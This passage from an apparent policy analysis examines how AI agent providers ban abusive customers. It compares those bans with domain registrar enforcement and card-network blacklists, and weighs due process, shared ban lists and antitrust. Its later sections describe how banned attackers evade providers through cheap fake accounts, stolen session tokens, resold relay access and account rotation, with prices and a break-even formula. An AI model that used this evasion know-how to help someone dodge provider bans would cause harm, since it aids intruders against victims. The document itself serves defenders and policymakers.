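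Other complaints are harder to judge because only the customer has described what happened. On November 7, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber reported losing an account without warning, despite belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity access program and using a hardware security key. The subscriber suspected that connecting to ChatGPT and Codex through VPN servers in different regions had triggered the ban. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), also described a Pro user whom OpenAI banned for an alleged link to an account it had closed earlier. This user denied having any other account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour.

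OpenAI had not explained these bans by November 8, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). Both customers could be innocent, since a shared VPN server can create a false link to a banned account. They could also have left out relevant facts.

A ban can also cut a customer off from more than the agent. On November 28, a developer named Noah tried to use Antigravity, which required him to verify his identity. While he was trying to do that, Google disabled his entire Google account. The company later called this "a mistake on our part" and blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts, not his use of AI. It restored the account within a day, but by then millions of people had seen his complaint and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem. As Sharma points out, most people in his position have only an appeal form.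 A Google account may hold a customer's email, photos and the means to reset their other passwords, so the company needs much stronger evidence to close one than to turn off a coding tool.

### Notice, review and the customer's work

A customer can't usefully answer an accusation they haven't seen. In a letter that Meduza published, Anthropic told a banned user in Georgia that staff had confirmed the automated findings, but didn't say what the violations were. OpenAI promises even less in writing, saying only that it "may" notify customers of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision if they appeal.

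Providers have good reason to keep some details secret, because a criminal who learns which signal led to a ban can avoid triggering it next time. But providers can describe the problem without revealing how they found it. If a provider wrote, "On March 4 your agent tried to log in to systems that appear to belong to a hospital", the hired tester would know which contract to send. The extortionist would learn little from the same notice, since they already know what their agent did.

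People can't carefully review every decision. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day, and spending five minutes on each would require roughly 950 full-time reviewers. When one script has opened thousands of fake accounts, reviewing a sample is probably enough. A customer with a year of ordinary work deserves an individual review, ideally by someone who understands security testing and didn't make the original decision.

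Customers also need access to their own work. After a ban, a developer who runs an agent on a laptop usually keeps the code but may lose the conversations that explain it and any unfinished work on the provider's machines. According to 凤凰网, some banned ChatGPT users lost access to notes and diaries. Anthropic lets banned users of its individual plans log in to export their data or delete the account, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. That restriction makes sense for stolen passwords or malware, but not for an honest customer's notes.

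Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, which can harm people who did nothing wrong. Any member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. This is sensible, but a business whose product depends on the API may be offline until Anthropic answers, and Anthropic warned on its help page that replies were taking longer than normal.

A developer banned from a coding agent may not have the same legal rights to challenge the decision as someone banned from a social network. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge certain moderation decisions, first through a free internal complaint process and then before an independent out-of-court body. OpenAI's EU report describes both routes but doesn't list Codex among the services it covers, and Anthropic applies its own reporting under the act only to certain features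 of Claude.ai.

The independent bodies haven't filled the gap so far. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under the act, hears disputes over suspended accounts, but its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists only the platforms Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

EU data protection law may help some individuals who are banned, because it restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, it generally lets the person ask for human review. Losing a hobby subscription probably isn't serious enough, but a freelancer who loses their main working tool has a better argument. In the United States, a banned customer mostly has to rely on the provider's terms of service.

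## Removing customers and warning others

When a provider bans a malicious customer, it needs to close the account, cancel all the customer's API keys, end logins on every device and stop any agents still working on the provider's machines. It needs to do all this at about the same time, or the customer can use any access that remains to finish the attack. It also has to save the session records before it would normally delete them, because victims, investigators and the customer's own appeal may depend on them.

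If the attacker was using a stolen key, the provider should replace the key and warn its owner, who may still have an intruder in their network. The provider also needs to warn anyone whose systems the agent broke into, with enough detail for them to find what it changed. But banning customers doesn't remove what they already have. For example, the Malian surveillance platform kept running after Anthropic closed the account used to build it.

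A provider can keep a removed customer from returning by refusing new accounts that use the same card, device or passport. Other providers don't know about the removal or have these details. Domain registrars, card networks and cloud hosts have all faced this problem, but only the card networks have built a list of people to avoid.

### What ICANN requires of registrars

Before April 2024, ICANN's contract required registrars to investigate and respond to reports of abuse, but not to stop the abuse. Registrars must now also act promptly once they have "actionable evidence" of phishing or another listed abuse.

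According to ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations*, evidence is actionable if the information readily available to the registrar is enough for a reasonable decision. A good report of phishing might include a screenshot, the name of the imitated bank and the full web address. If something is missing, the registrar must still investigate and should consider what it can reasonably look up itself, such as the customer's account activity.

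ICANN sets no fixed deadline for acting "promptly" and judges each case separately. In one of its two examples, a new customer registered a domain five days ago, and it hosts only a fake bank login page. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days and may also lock it so that the customer can't move it to another registrar.

In the other example, a chain of car dealerships has owned the domain for three years, and the phishing page is on one franchisee's part of the site. Suspending the domain would cut off the whole company's email and every other dealership's website, so the registrar instead tells the owner to remove the page by a certain date. A coding agent provider faces a similar choice when a thief uses one of a company's API keys, but the choice is easier because the provider can cancel that key without affecting the rest of the account.

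### What the compliance data show

ICANN enforces the duty against registrars and registries (the companies that run domain endings such as .top). From April 2024 to early December 2025, it opened 463 investigations under the new rules and issued four formal breach notices, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). These cases led directly to action against more than 22,000 malicious domains. By April 2026, the totals had risen to nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*.

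ICANN settles most cases informally and doesn't name the companies involved. It may require a plan to fix whatever caused the failure, and companies had completed 37 such plans by the end of 2025. These plans probably matter more than the individual takedowns. One registry that introduced new systems after a breach notice detected and acted against more than 450,000 malicious domains within a few months, about 20 times the number that ICANN's cases had dealt with directly.

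Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints and rejected 97 percent of them as invalid. The figure would have been about 95 percent without May, which had a flood of 6,000 invalid complaints. The domains in these complaints may well have been malicious, since ICANN checks only whether a complaint falls within its contracts and, if so, whether the registrar did its duty. In one case, a group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN the same day, before the registrars had time to act.

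ICANN's cases also cover only a small part of the problem. Of the nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under endings such as .com, more than 8.4 million were on blocklists by May 2026, according to a summary of research by the consultancy Interisle in MacFie (2026). A blocklist entry isn't proof of abuse, and the periods don't match exactly, but 25,000 is tiny by comparison. ICANN's board has cautioned that compliance figures can't measure the amendments' overall effect, because compliance staff see only the cases that reach them, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's governmental committee.

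Registrars appear to act on most abuse reports, but rarely within a day. The share of reports that led to successful action rose from 84 to 94 percent by the end of 2024, according to SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*. The DNS Research Federation, which checks each reported address at set intervals, found that the share dealt with within 24 hours rose from about 3 percent in September 2024 to just under 10 percent by March 2025. The two figures come from different data, but they could both be right, because a phishing site suspended after a week counts as a success in the first figure but not in the second.

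The 24-hour figure is a better indicator of harm because attackers abandon most of their domains within about a day of activating them, according to the DNS Research Federation. A suspension after a week therefore usually removes a site that nobody is using. The security service URLAbuse (2024) reported 4,324 .top domains on July 29, 2024, and the registry had suspended 4,278 of them (99 percent) by October 5, though this may have taken up to ten weeks. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports that in April it suspended 79 percent of the domains named in complaints and took 2.0 days on average to respond.

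None of these studies had a control group, and the 24-hour series starts five months after the new rules took effect, so registrars may have improved for other reasons.

### The first registrar to lose its license over abuse

In August 2026 ICANN for the first time terminated a registrar for ignoring abuse. The company, Trustname, advertised itself as "bulletproof" and let customers who had seriously broken its rules take their domains elsewhere. Some of those domains impersonated banks and a government tax agency, and Trustname did nothing for weeks. It received four breach notices in 78 days, according to NetBeacon Institute's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026).

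Termination stops Trustname from selling domains under any ending that ICANN oversees, such as .com or .org. ICANN's procedure transfers all of its customers' existing domains to another registrar, at no cost and with the same expiry dates. This protects honest customers, who would otherwise lose their websites because of their registrar's behavior. But the new registrar also inherits the phishers. It must act on any evidence against their domains, but ICANN doesn't give it a list of these customers.

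GNSO's proposed rule on associated domains doesn't require registrars to coordinate with one another, so a phisher who loses an account at one registrar could still start again at another with a clean record.

### MATCH, the card networks' list

A dishonest merchant has a harder time starting again. Mastercard runs a database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), which an acquirer (a merchant's bank) must search before accepting a new merchant, according to the trade publication The Green Sheet. An acquirer that drops a merchant for one of 13 listed reasons must add the merchant to MATCH within five days, according to the fraud-prevention company Kount.

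Some reasons for listing a merchant are matters of fact, but others leave room for judgment, such as "laundering" (submitting card payments that weren't genuine sales by that merchant). Even the criterion for excessive chargebacks (payments that cardholders have disputed) was ambiguous until Mastercard specified the period it covers. According to The Green Sheet, a merchant now meets it if chargebacks over the previous three months exceed 1.5 percent of card sales and total at least $5,000. A small shop that made 1,000 card sales in that time could meet both thresholds with 16 disputes averaging $320, and it would go on the list if its acquirer then dropped it.

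An entry on Mastercard's list lasts five years and covers the owners and guarantors as well as the business, so forming a new company does little to help them avoid the listing. Mastercard doesn't forbid acquirers from accepting a listed merchant, but many refuse, and others charge more or demand a larger reserve.

Merchants have few ways to contest a listing. They can't search the database and usually find out when another acquirer turns them down, according to Designerly's *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)*. Only the acquirer that added the merchant can remove it, according to the payment company PayCompass. In practice it will do so only if the listing was a mistake or the merchant was listed for poor card-data security and has since fixed it, according to The Green Sheet. A merchant who disputes the facts therefore has to persuade the acquirer that accused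 it, which gains nothing by admitting an error.

There seems to be no public figure for how many MATCH listings are wrong or how much fraud MATCH prevents. It does make it slower for a listed merchant to start again, because the merchant needs a new acquirer and every acquirer checks the same list. A phisher who loses a domain can buy another in minutes for a few dollars.

### Making the merchant's bank pay

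The card networks also penalize acquirers for keeping bad merchants. Under Mastercard's long-standing program, a merchant counts as excessive if it has at least 100 chargebacks in a month and they amount to at least 1.5 percent of its sales. The acquirer then faces charges that grow the longer the problem lasts.

Visa also sets a limit for the acquirer as a whole, treating it as excessive if fraud reports and disputes together reach 0.7 percent of the online and telephone sales it handles. An acquirer with a million such sales a month would reach the limit at 7,000 reports and disputes. One merchant with 20,000 of those sales and a 10 percent dispute rate would account for 2,000, more than a quarter of the limit, with only 2 percent of the sales. Mastercard's new Global Merchant Audit Program also adds categories for acquirers with too many disputes, according to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard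 GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*.

These limits work because cardholders report the harm and the network can count it. They also encourage acquirers to drop merchants who are merely risky, just as banks closed the accounts of money-transfer companies. A provider of coding agents could similarly suspend a reseller if more than a certain share of its users turn out to be malicious. But victims of an intrusion can rarely tell which reseller, or even which model, the intruder used. The provider would have to rely on its own detection, and a reseller that hid its users well would appear to have few malicious ones.

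### Abuse reports to cloud hosts

Cloud hosts learn about many malicious customers through complaints from outsiders. Someone whose network is under attack looks up the attacking internet address in a public register, which names the company that controls it and usually gives an email address for complaints. A useful report includes log entries and the exact time of the attack, with the time zone. The host may have given the same internet address to a different customer an hour later, so without the time it could punish the wrong customer.

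The host often forwards the complaint to the customer first, because many attacks come from servers that someone has hijacked from honest customers. If the customer doesn't answer or the attack is serious, the host disconnects the server. It normally keeps the disk for a while, in case the customer turns out to be a victim or the police ask for a copy.

It is difficult to measure how fast hosts respond. Researchers can't see when a host closed an account, so they visit the malicious page repeatedly and note when it disappears. But Bunton (2026), of the NetBeacon Institute, points out that an error message could mean either that the host suspended the account or just that the site blocks visitors from the researcher's country. It may also be unclear whether the host, the registrar or the attacker took the page down. eco's *How is DNS abuse actually measured* (2025) describes a domain that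 stopped working, then came back, possibly after its owner objected. Later, only the malicious page was removed. A researcher could reasonably record the abuse as ending when the domain first stopped working or when the page was removed.

Average removal times can also mislead. A host that receives ten reports, removes six servers after one day and never removes the other four can truthfully advertise an average removal time of one day. The DNS Research Federation avoids this by recording what share of all reported addresses is gone after 1, 3, 7 and 14 days, and so on up to a year.

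AI companies could publish a similar measure, but it should count from the agent's first harmful action, since there is often no outside complaint. The provider can usually find the time of that action in its own logs. For the ShinyHunters affiliates' stolen key, the delay may have been about three weeks, though Anthropic hasn't published when it first noticed the affiliates.

### What AI companies tell each other

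Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's public reports mostly describe selected attackers and their methods. They sometimes include technical indicators, such as internet addresses, domains and fingerprints of malicious files, which other companies can search for in their own records. Anthropic caught two of the North Korean malware group's accounts this way.

After the campaigns to copy Claude, Anthropic began privately sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It doesn't name the recipients, describe the indicators or explain what agreement covers the sharing. No major AI company appears to have announced that it gives competitors banned customers' names, documents or payment details.

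The main industry body for this work is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats and worrying capabilities. This could include a new way to bypass a model's safeguards or a hacking group's methods. The forum has not described the arrangement as a shared list of banned customers. Many companies that host open models or resell access aren't members, so they might not receive a warning.

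### The antitrust problem

AI companies compete with each other, so an agreement among them not to sell to someone may be an illegal boycott. The risk is greater when the excluded customer is also a competitor, as in the distillation cases, or is a small security firm whose rivals keep their access.

One reply is that companies can share facts without agreeing on how to act on them. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that an address belongs to an extortionist, and OpenAI investigates and makes its own decision, the two companies have not agreed to refuse service. In 2014, US antitrust agencies similarly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and contains little about prices or business plans.

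Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes. They first had to remove personal information they knew wasn't directly related to the threat. The law was written to expire, and it lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent system. It is also much better suited to sharing an attacker's server address than a file on a customer under suspicion.

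Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US banks that notify FinCEN tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from liability for doing so. AI companies appear to have nothing equivalent. A similar protection for AI companies, limited to sharing information about customers involved in confirmed intrusions, would address the legal risk more directly than a general exemption.

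### Reports to governments

Anthropic notified authorities about the data extortionist, the Chinese espionage group and the ShinyHunters affiliates, apparently by choice. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but no general US law appears to require an AI company to report a customer who used its agent to break into a network.

Newer AI safety laws mostly concern much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm done by an extortionist who robbed 17 organizations and demanded up to $500,000 from each would fall far short of that. In 2024,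 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but not those who misused finished ones.

A duty to report malicious users would need a carefully chosen trigger. If the law punished companies for missing a suspicious customer but not for reporting an innocent one, they would report nearly everybody they flagged, as banks tend to do. Abuse is probably rare, so most of those reports would concern honest customers, and police could receive their conversations. A duty to report confirmed intrusions would produce far fewer reports. Each would involve a victim whom the authorities could warn, which is probably the most useful thing they can do in the first few days.

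### Should there be a shared list of banned users?

The case for a list like MATCH is that a ban from one provider doesn't keep an attacker off the others. Someone Anthropic bans for extortion can open a Codex account the same day, and OpenAI has to discover the extortion for itself, perhaps after several more victims. A shared list would also make identity checks more effective, because a criminal who used a real passport could lose access to every major provider at once.

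But a list would probably work less well for coding agents than for card payments. A merchant needs a bank account to receive the money, and that account can be traced to a person. An attacker needs only an account that works for a few weeks, and can open one with a stolen identity or take over someone else's. The attacker could also use an open model, which has no customer list.

The list would also affect honest people more than malicious ones. Suppose the providers list 1,000 customers, 950 of them correctly. The 50 honest customers need a coding agent for work and have only one identity each, so they all apply elsewhere under their own names. Most of the malicious customers avoid their listed identities, and only 100 reuse one. Other providers then get 150 matches, and a third of them are honest people, even though the list was 95 percent accurate.

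Some of the 950 correct entries could also hurt innocent people. If an attacker signed up with a stolen passport, the entry identifies the passport's real owner. That person may never have used a coding agent and would discover the problem only when a provider rejected them.

An automatic shared list would also spread mistakes quickly. The customers whom OpenAI wrongly suspended in June 2026 could have lost access to Claude and Gemini within minutes, and Anthropic and Google would have needed to receive and act on OpenAI's correction before restoring it. Providers also disagree about what deserves a ban. OpenAI banned some people for reverse engineering, while Claude Code generally just refused similar work.

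The damage depends a great deal on what the providers share.

| What a provider shares | How it helps others | Risk to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's method | They can build a detector for it | Very low |
| Fingerprints of malware, addresses of attack servers | They can search for the same attacker | Low, unless others share the address |
| The device behind several stolen keys | They can find other keys the thief is using | Low, if they replace the keys and keep the accounts open |
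| A payment card or passport number | They can recognize a returning customer | Serious if the card or passport was stolen |
| A name and the reason for a ban | They can refuse the person | High, because names are common and reasons may be wrong |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first three rows. A relay with 20,000 accounts has to run its traffic through machines, and a provider that recognizes those machines can identify the relay without knowing anyone's name. Sharing passport numbers makes sense only for the worst confirmed cases, such as extortion or theft of patient records, and only after a person has reviewed the evidence and the customer has had a chance to appeal.

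Even then, a match should lead to a check, not an automatic refusal. The second provider could ask for a live selfie, which may clear someone whose passport was stolen, or limit the account to ordinary programming until an analyst reviews it. It should ban the customer only on evidence it has seen itself, which would also help with the antitrust problem.

An AI list should avoid several problems with MATCH. Merchants often learn that they are on MATCH only when they are rejected, their entries take five years to expire, and they can appeal only to the company that listed them. An AI list should notify people when it adds them, unless that would endanger an investigation, and drop most entries after a year or so, since stolen identities and devices soon change hands. It would also need someone other than the provider that made the entry to hear disputes. The domain industry is still debating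 this. The NetBeacon Institute proposed in 2025 that registrants should have a way to challenge a registrar's or registry's mistakes, but ICANN's community chose to work on other proposals first.

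## Evasion through fake, stolen and resold accounts

A banned attacker who can't return under the same identity can buy another account. Sellers offer newly made accounts, logins stolen from paying customers, and access through relays, which forward the buyer's requests through accounts they control. The sellers' prices are a useful test of a provider's checks. If a check adds only ten cents to the price of an account, it won't stop anyone who expects to make money from the account.

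Many of the figures below come from companies that sell protection against these markets and so have some reason to make the markets look large.

### Fake accounts

Many online services text a code to each new customer's phone, and sellers offer throwaway numbers that can receive it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the prices of these numbers in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which they launched in December 2025. The index is free to use and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

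The researchers collected a year of data from four sellers and found that a number typically costs less than 30 cents, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram and 12 cents for Amazon.

The price of verifying a fake account by SMS depends heavily on the phone number's country. The University of Cambridge reports that US and UK verifications are almost as cheap as Russian ones, while Japanese and Australian ones are expensive because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* puts the price near $5 in Japan and around $3 in Australia. National rules on SIM cards therefore seem to raise the price of fake accounts more than most platforms' own checks do. But a platform that accepts numbers from any country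 gets little benefit from Japan's rules.

These prices are for one text message, not a working account, and none of the reported averages is for an AI service. A Claude account requires more than a phone number. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists an overseas credit card and a matching billing address among the requirements.

Prices for complete AI accounts are harder to find. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a seller who asked for $40 in cryptocurrency for a ready-made account on an AI video service. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so the $40 is better evidence of what a buyer might pay than of what an account costs to make.

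Phone checks were also cheap to defeat a decade ago. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses prices that Thomas and colleagues published in 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts. Sellers charged $140 for a thousand verification codes, or 14 cents each, and $140 to $420 for a thousand SIM cards.

One SIM card can also verify several accounts. In the same data, 58 percent of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that were linked by phone. If a 42-cent card verifies five accounts, each costs the attacker about 8 cents, so a provider that assumes one card per account will overestimate that cost fivefold.

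Sellers can also hire people to open accounts by hand. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) found a client on a site for small online jobs who paid about $252 for 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Many different people had made the accounts, so methods that look for accounts with a single creator couldn't be expected to find them. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that disposable phone numbers were also receiving millions of messages a year for creating fake accounts, up from thousands in 2018.

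A passport and selfie check should be harder to defeat, but according to Tom's Hardware, which cites reporting by ChinaTalk's Qian, suppliers have recruited people in lower-income countries to pass Anthropic's identity checks in person. The passport is genuine and the face matches it, so the check correctly identifies the recruit, who will never use the account.

There's no published price for this service. In an earlier black market, sellers offered iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a verified Claude account cost about that much, it would be about 300 times the price of a ten-cent phone code. That could be too expensive for a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but it would hardly matter to the data extortionist, who demanded at least $75,000 from each victim.

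Okta counted more than 105,000 attempts by probable bots to register with the AI video service, from only 251 internet addresses, but two Okta articles disagree on when these attempts occurred. *Free tokens for sale* dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, or about 95 a day. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) puts them in a single month of 2026, or about 3,500 a day. Neither reports how many attempts succeeded. Okta sells tools for blocking fake sign-ups and recommends them in both articles.

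### Stolen sessions and keys

The owner of a stolen account has already passed the provider's checks and built up a history of honest use. Thieves often get these accounts through infostealers, malware that copies passwords and session tokens from infected computers. A session token is the code that keeps a browser logged in, so anyone who has a valid one may be able to use the account without a password or a second login step.

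In a follow-up study, Okta analyzed infostealer data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. Criminals had released the data free on Telegram on August 2, 2026, to attract customers to their paid subscriptions. The data contained 561 Anthropic session tokens, of which 164 had not expired, and 24 working API keys for four AI-related services.

About 7 percent of the machines had an Anthropic token. Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but it appears to count ordinary Google logins, which most people have for email. An unexpired token may also no longer work, for example because its owner has logged out. Okta sells a service that detects reused sessions, so it has a commercial interest in the larger figure. The batch was small, though, and the tokens in it were free.

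Thieves who hijack access to AI models have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day for some victims, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), which summarizes cases investigated by Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. Mandiant sells help with such incidents. In one case, the thieves made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Several victims had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used in their cloud accounts.

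One reseller offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim company paid almost $1 million for the computing. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to match the victim's loss. A thief can still profit at $60 a month because someone else pays nearly all the costs. These incidents were serious enough to bring in investigators, so the typical theft is probably much smaller.

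Criminals use some stolen keys to attack other people. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys and is for sale on a restricted criminal forum. The seller claims that the tool produced 1,072 findings across 199 machines, but the security company Bitsight, which discovered the advertisement, couldn't verify this.

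### A paying customer suspended after a theft

Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in England, noticed on August 4, 2026 that his Claude usage was climbing on a day when he wasn't working, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers*. The next day he turned off everything connected to Claude. His usage still rose from 45 to 55 percent of his limit.

De Swardt asked Anthropic for an itemized list of what had used up his allowance. He didn't get one, according to *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's story. Instead, Anthropic suspended his account, canceled its sessions and Claude Code tokens, and refunded £44.49 of his $200 monthly subscription. He relied on AI agents for his own and his clients' businesses and said the suspension hurt his work. He got the account back about two weeks later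 but switched to another service.

Anthropic told De Swardt that someone had used a compromised session to create unauthorized Claude Code tokens. An outside service had probably then used his account to process other people's requests, as a relay does. But Anthropic couldn't determine how the service got access. Its evidence was consistent with either theft or a customer connecting his own account to the service. De Swardt found no sign of malware on his computer.

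Anthropic treated other affected customers more gently. Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* reports that Anthropic signed them out, removed their saved payment cards and told them that malware had probably stolen their sessions. Anthropic also refunded some of them. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the hijackings to malware on users' devices, not a flaw in Claude.

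Signing the customer out is usually the better response to a stolen session, because it removes the thief and lets the owner keep the account. A suspension makes more sense if the owner may be renting out the account. Providers could reduce confusion by showing customers which devices and sessions used their allowance. De Swardt knew he hadn't been working that day, so he could have identified the thief's sessions from an itemized list.

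### Relays

Many relays exist because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), Dagher, Xiao and Feldman describe relays that advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. These relays take payment in yuan and reach Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The article, published by the law and security site Lawfare, argues that the US government already has the means to pursue the relays.

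The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, by one occupant's count, about six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models.

Most relay customers probably aren't hackers. Lawfare lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among them, along with companies copying American models. They pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. An attacker who buys from a relay gets some cover, because the relay sends the attack traffic through the same accounts as other customers' requests.

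Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, divides the market into four layers:

- Merchants sell accounts and payment cards in bulk.
- Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into one supply.
- Relays sell access to that supply, with billing and customer support.
- Developers, small companies and commercial model copiers use it.

The layers often overlap, and many operators run both a pool and a relay. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also lists identity brokers, phone verification services and payment processors. With so many suppliers, a provider that bans one relay's accounts may not interrupt the supply for long.

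Lenhard, writing on the blog of the security vendor Vectoral, found steeper discounts than Lawfare did. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays he ranked charged a median of 94 to 98 percent below official prices. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Some of the savings come from free sign-up credits or from splitting one subscription among several people. Relays may also sell records of their customers' requests or substitute a cheaper model without telling them. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays and found widespread substitution. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a medical test, while the official service scored nearly 84 percent. An attacker who uses a relay may therefore get a worse model than advertised, and the relay's operator can read everything the attacker sends.

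The largest count of relays comes from Team Cymru, which sells threat intelligence based on internet traffic. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them.

Some of these servers may be shared by a few colleagues rather than run as businesses. Team Cymru also couldn't see what customers were asking the models to do. It found 17 relays that sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received only 1.4 gigabytes back. This could indicate large-scale copying of the model, but ordinary coding agents may produce a similar pattern because they send long files and often get short commands in return. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected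 AI companies, which can look for accounts connecting from them.

Payments may provide another way to identify relay operators. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, but the other 60 percent of relays apparently relied entirely on other payment methods, such as WeChat and Alipay. Those companies know who their account holders are, but they have little obligation to tell an American AI provider. Chainalysis also found that payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rose after US companies released new models, but it couldn't confirm why.

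### Software that repackages free access

Many AI companies give every user a small free allowance through a website or app. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied software that turns these allowances into an API for other programs. They found 513 open-source projects drawing on 64 AI services and traced 1,588 separate paths from a project to a service's model.

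On 304 of these paths, or 19.1 percent, the software could select or rotate among several accounts. An operator with ten accounts could then use ten free allowances while each account stayed within its limit. The study found code that could do this, but no evidence of how many people had used it or how many accounts they had.

About 93 percent of the software projects began in 2026, although older ones may have disappeared. The ten most popular projects received 89 percent of all the stars that GitHub users had given the group.

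The study excludes paths that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so its 19.1 percent doesn't describe relays in general. It also found that 35 of the 62 services with available terms restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims of free allowances.

Having several paid accounts can be legitimate. An Anthropic employee said in February 2026 that customers could have more than one Max subscription and that enforcement targeted people who resold access, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

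### When an account pays for itself

An attacker or reseller can afford to keep replacing banned accounts as long as each one earns more than it costs. An account pays if:

value per day × expected days before removal > cost of the account

Suppose an account is worth $15 a day to a reseller. If it costs $1, it pays for itself in 96 minutes, so the provider would have to remove such accounts sooner than that, on average, to make them unprofitable. If it costs $20, the provider has 32 hours. The table also shows an intruder who expects to make $1,000 a day.

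| Cost of the account | Time to pay for itself at $15 a day | Time to pay for itself at $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10 minutes | 9 seconds |
| $1 | 1.6 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| $20 | 32 hours | 29 minutes |
| $200 | 13 days | 4.8 hours |

By this rule, doubling the cost of an account has the same effect as removing it twice as fast. If the reseller's $20 accounts last two days, each earns $30, for a $10 profit. The provider can turn that into a loss by raising the cost above $30 or cutting the average life below 32 hours.

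Making accounts more expensive for intruders to obtain usually means more checks for every new customer, including honest ones. Removing intruders faster gives analysts less time to consider innocent explanations, so it may lead to more wrongful bans. But it also gives intruders less time to do damage, which a higher price doesn't do once they have paid it.

Raising the cost of an account should work best against resellers who rely on free credit. One reseller that Okta studied had 881 registered users and charged them 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Its operators said they used promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon was then giving new cloud customers. Selling all $100 at those rates would bring in $5 to $15, so an account that cost more than $15 would lose money even if nobody removed it. Amazon could get much the same effect by giving away less credit.

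It would do far less against intruders. At $1,000 a day, even a $200 account pays for itself in under five hours, and the ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Providers also wouldn't want to charge every student $200 to open an account. For intrusions, the provider should worry less about whether the account is profitable than about how many victims the attacker can reach before losing it.

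Attackers can also spread the cost of one identity over several accounts. If a $20 identity opens five accounts worth $15 a day each, the accounts bring in $75 a day and recover the $20 in 6.4 hours. OpenAI's rule that an ID can verify only one organization every 90 days helps prevent this.

Linking accounts can help too. Suppose the provider detects accounts independently and at random, and each would last an average of *T* days. With five accounts, the first detection comes after *T*/5 days on average. If the provider then removes all five, they will have earned 5 × $15 × *T*/5, or $15 × *T*, the same as one account would have earned. It then takes 32 hours to pay for the identity, as before. In practice the provider will miss some links, so the operator will keep part of the advantage.

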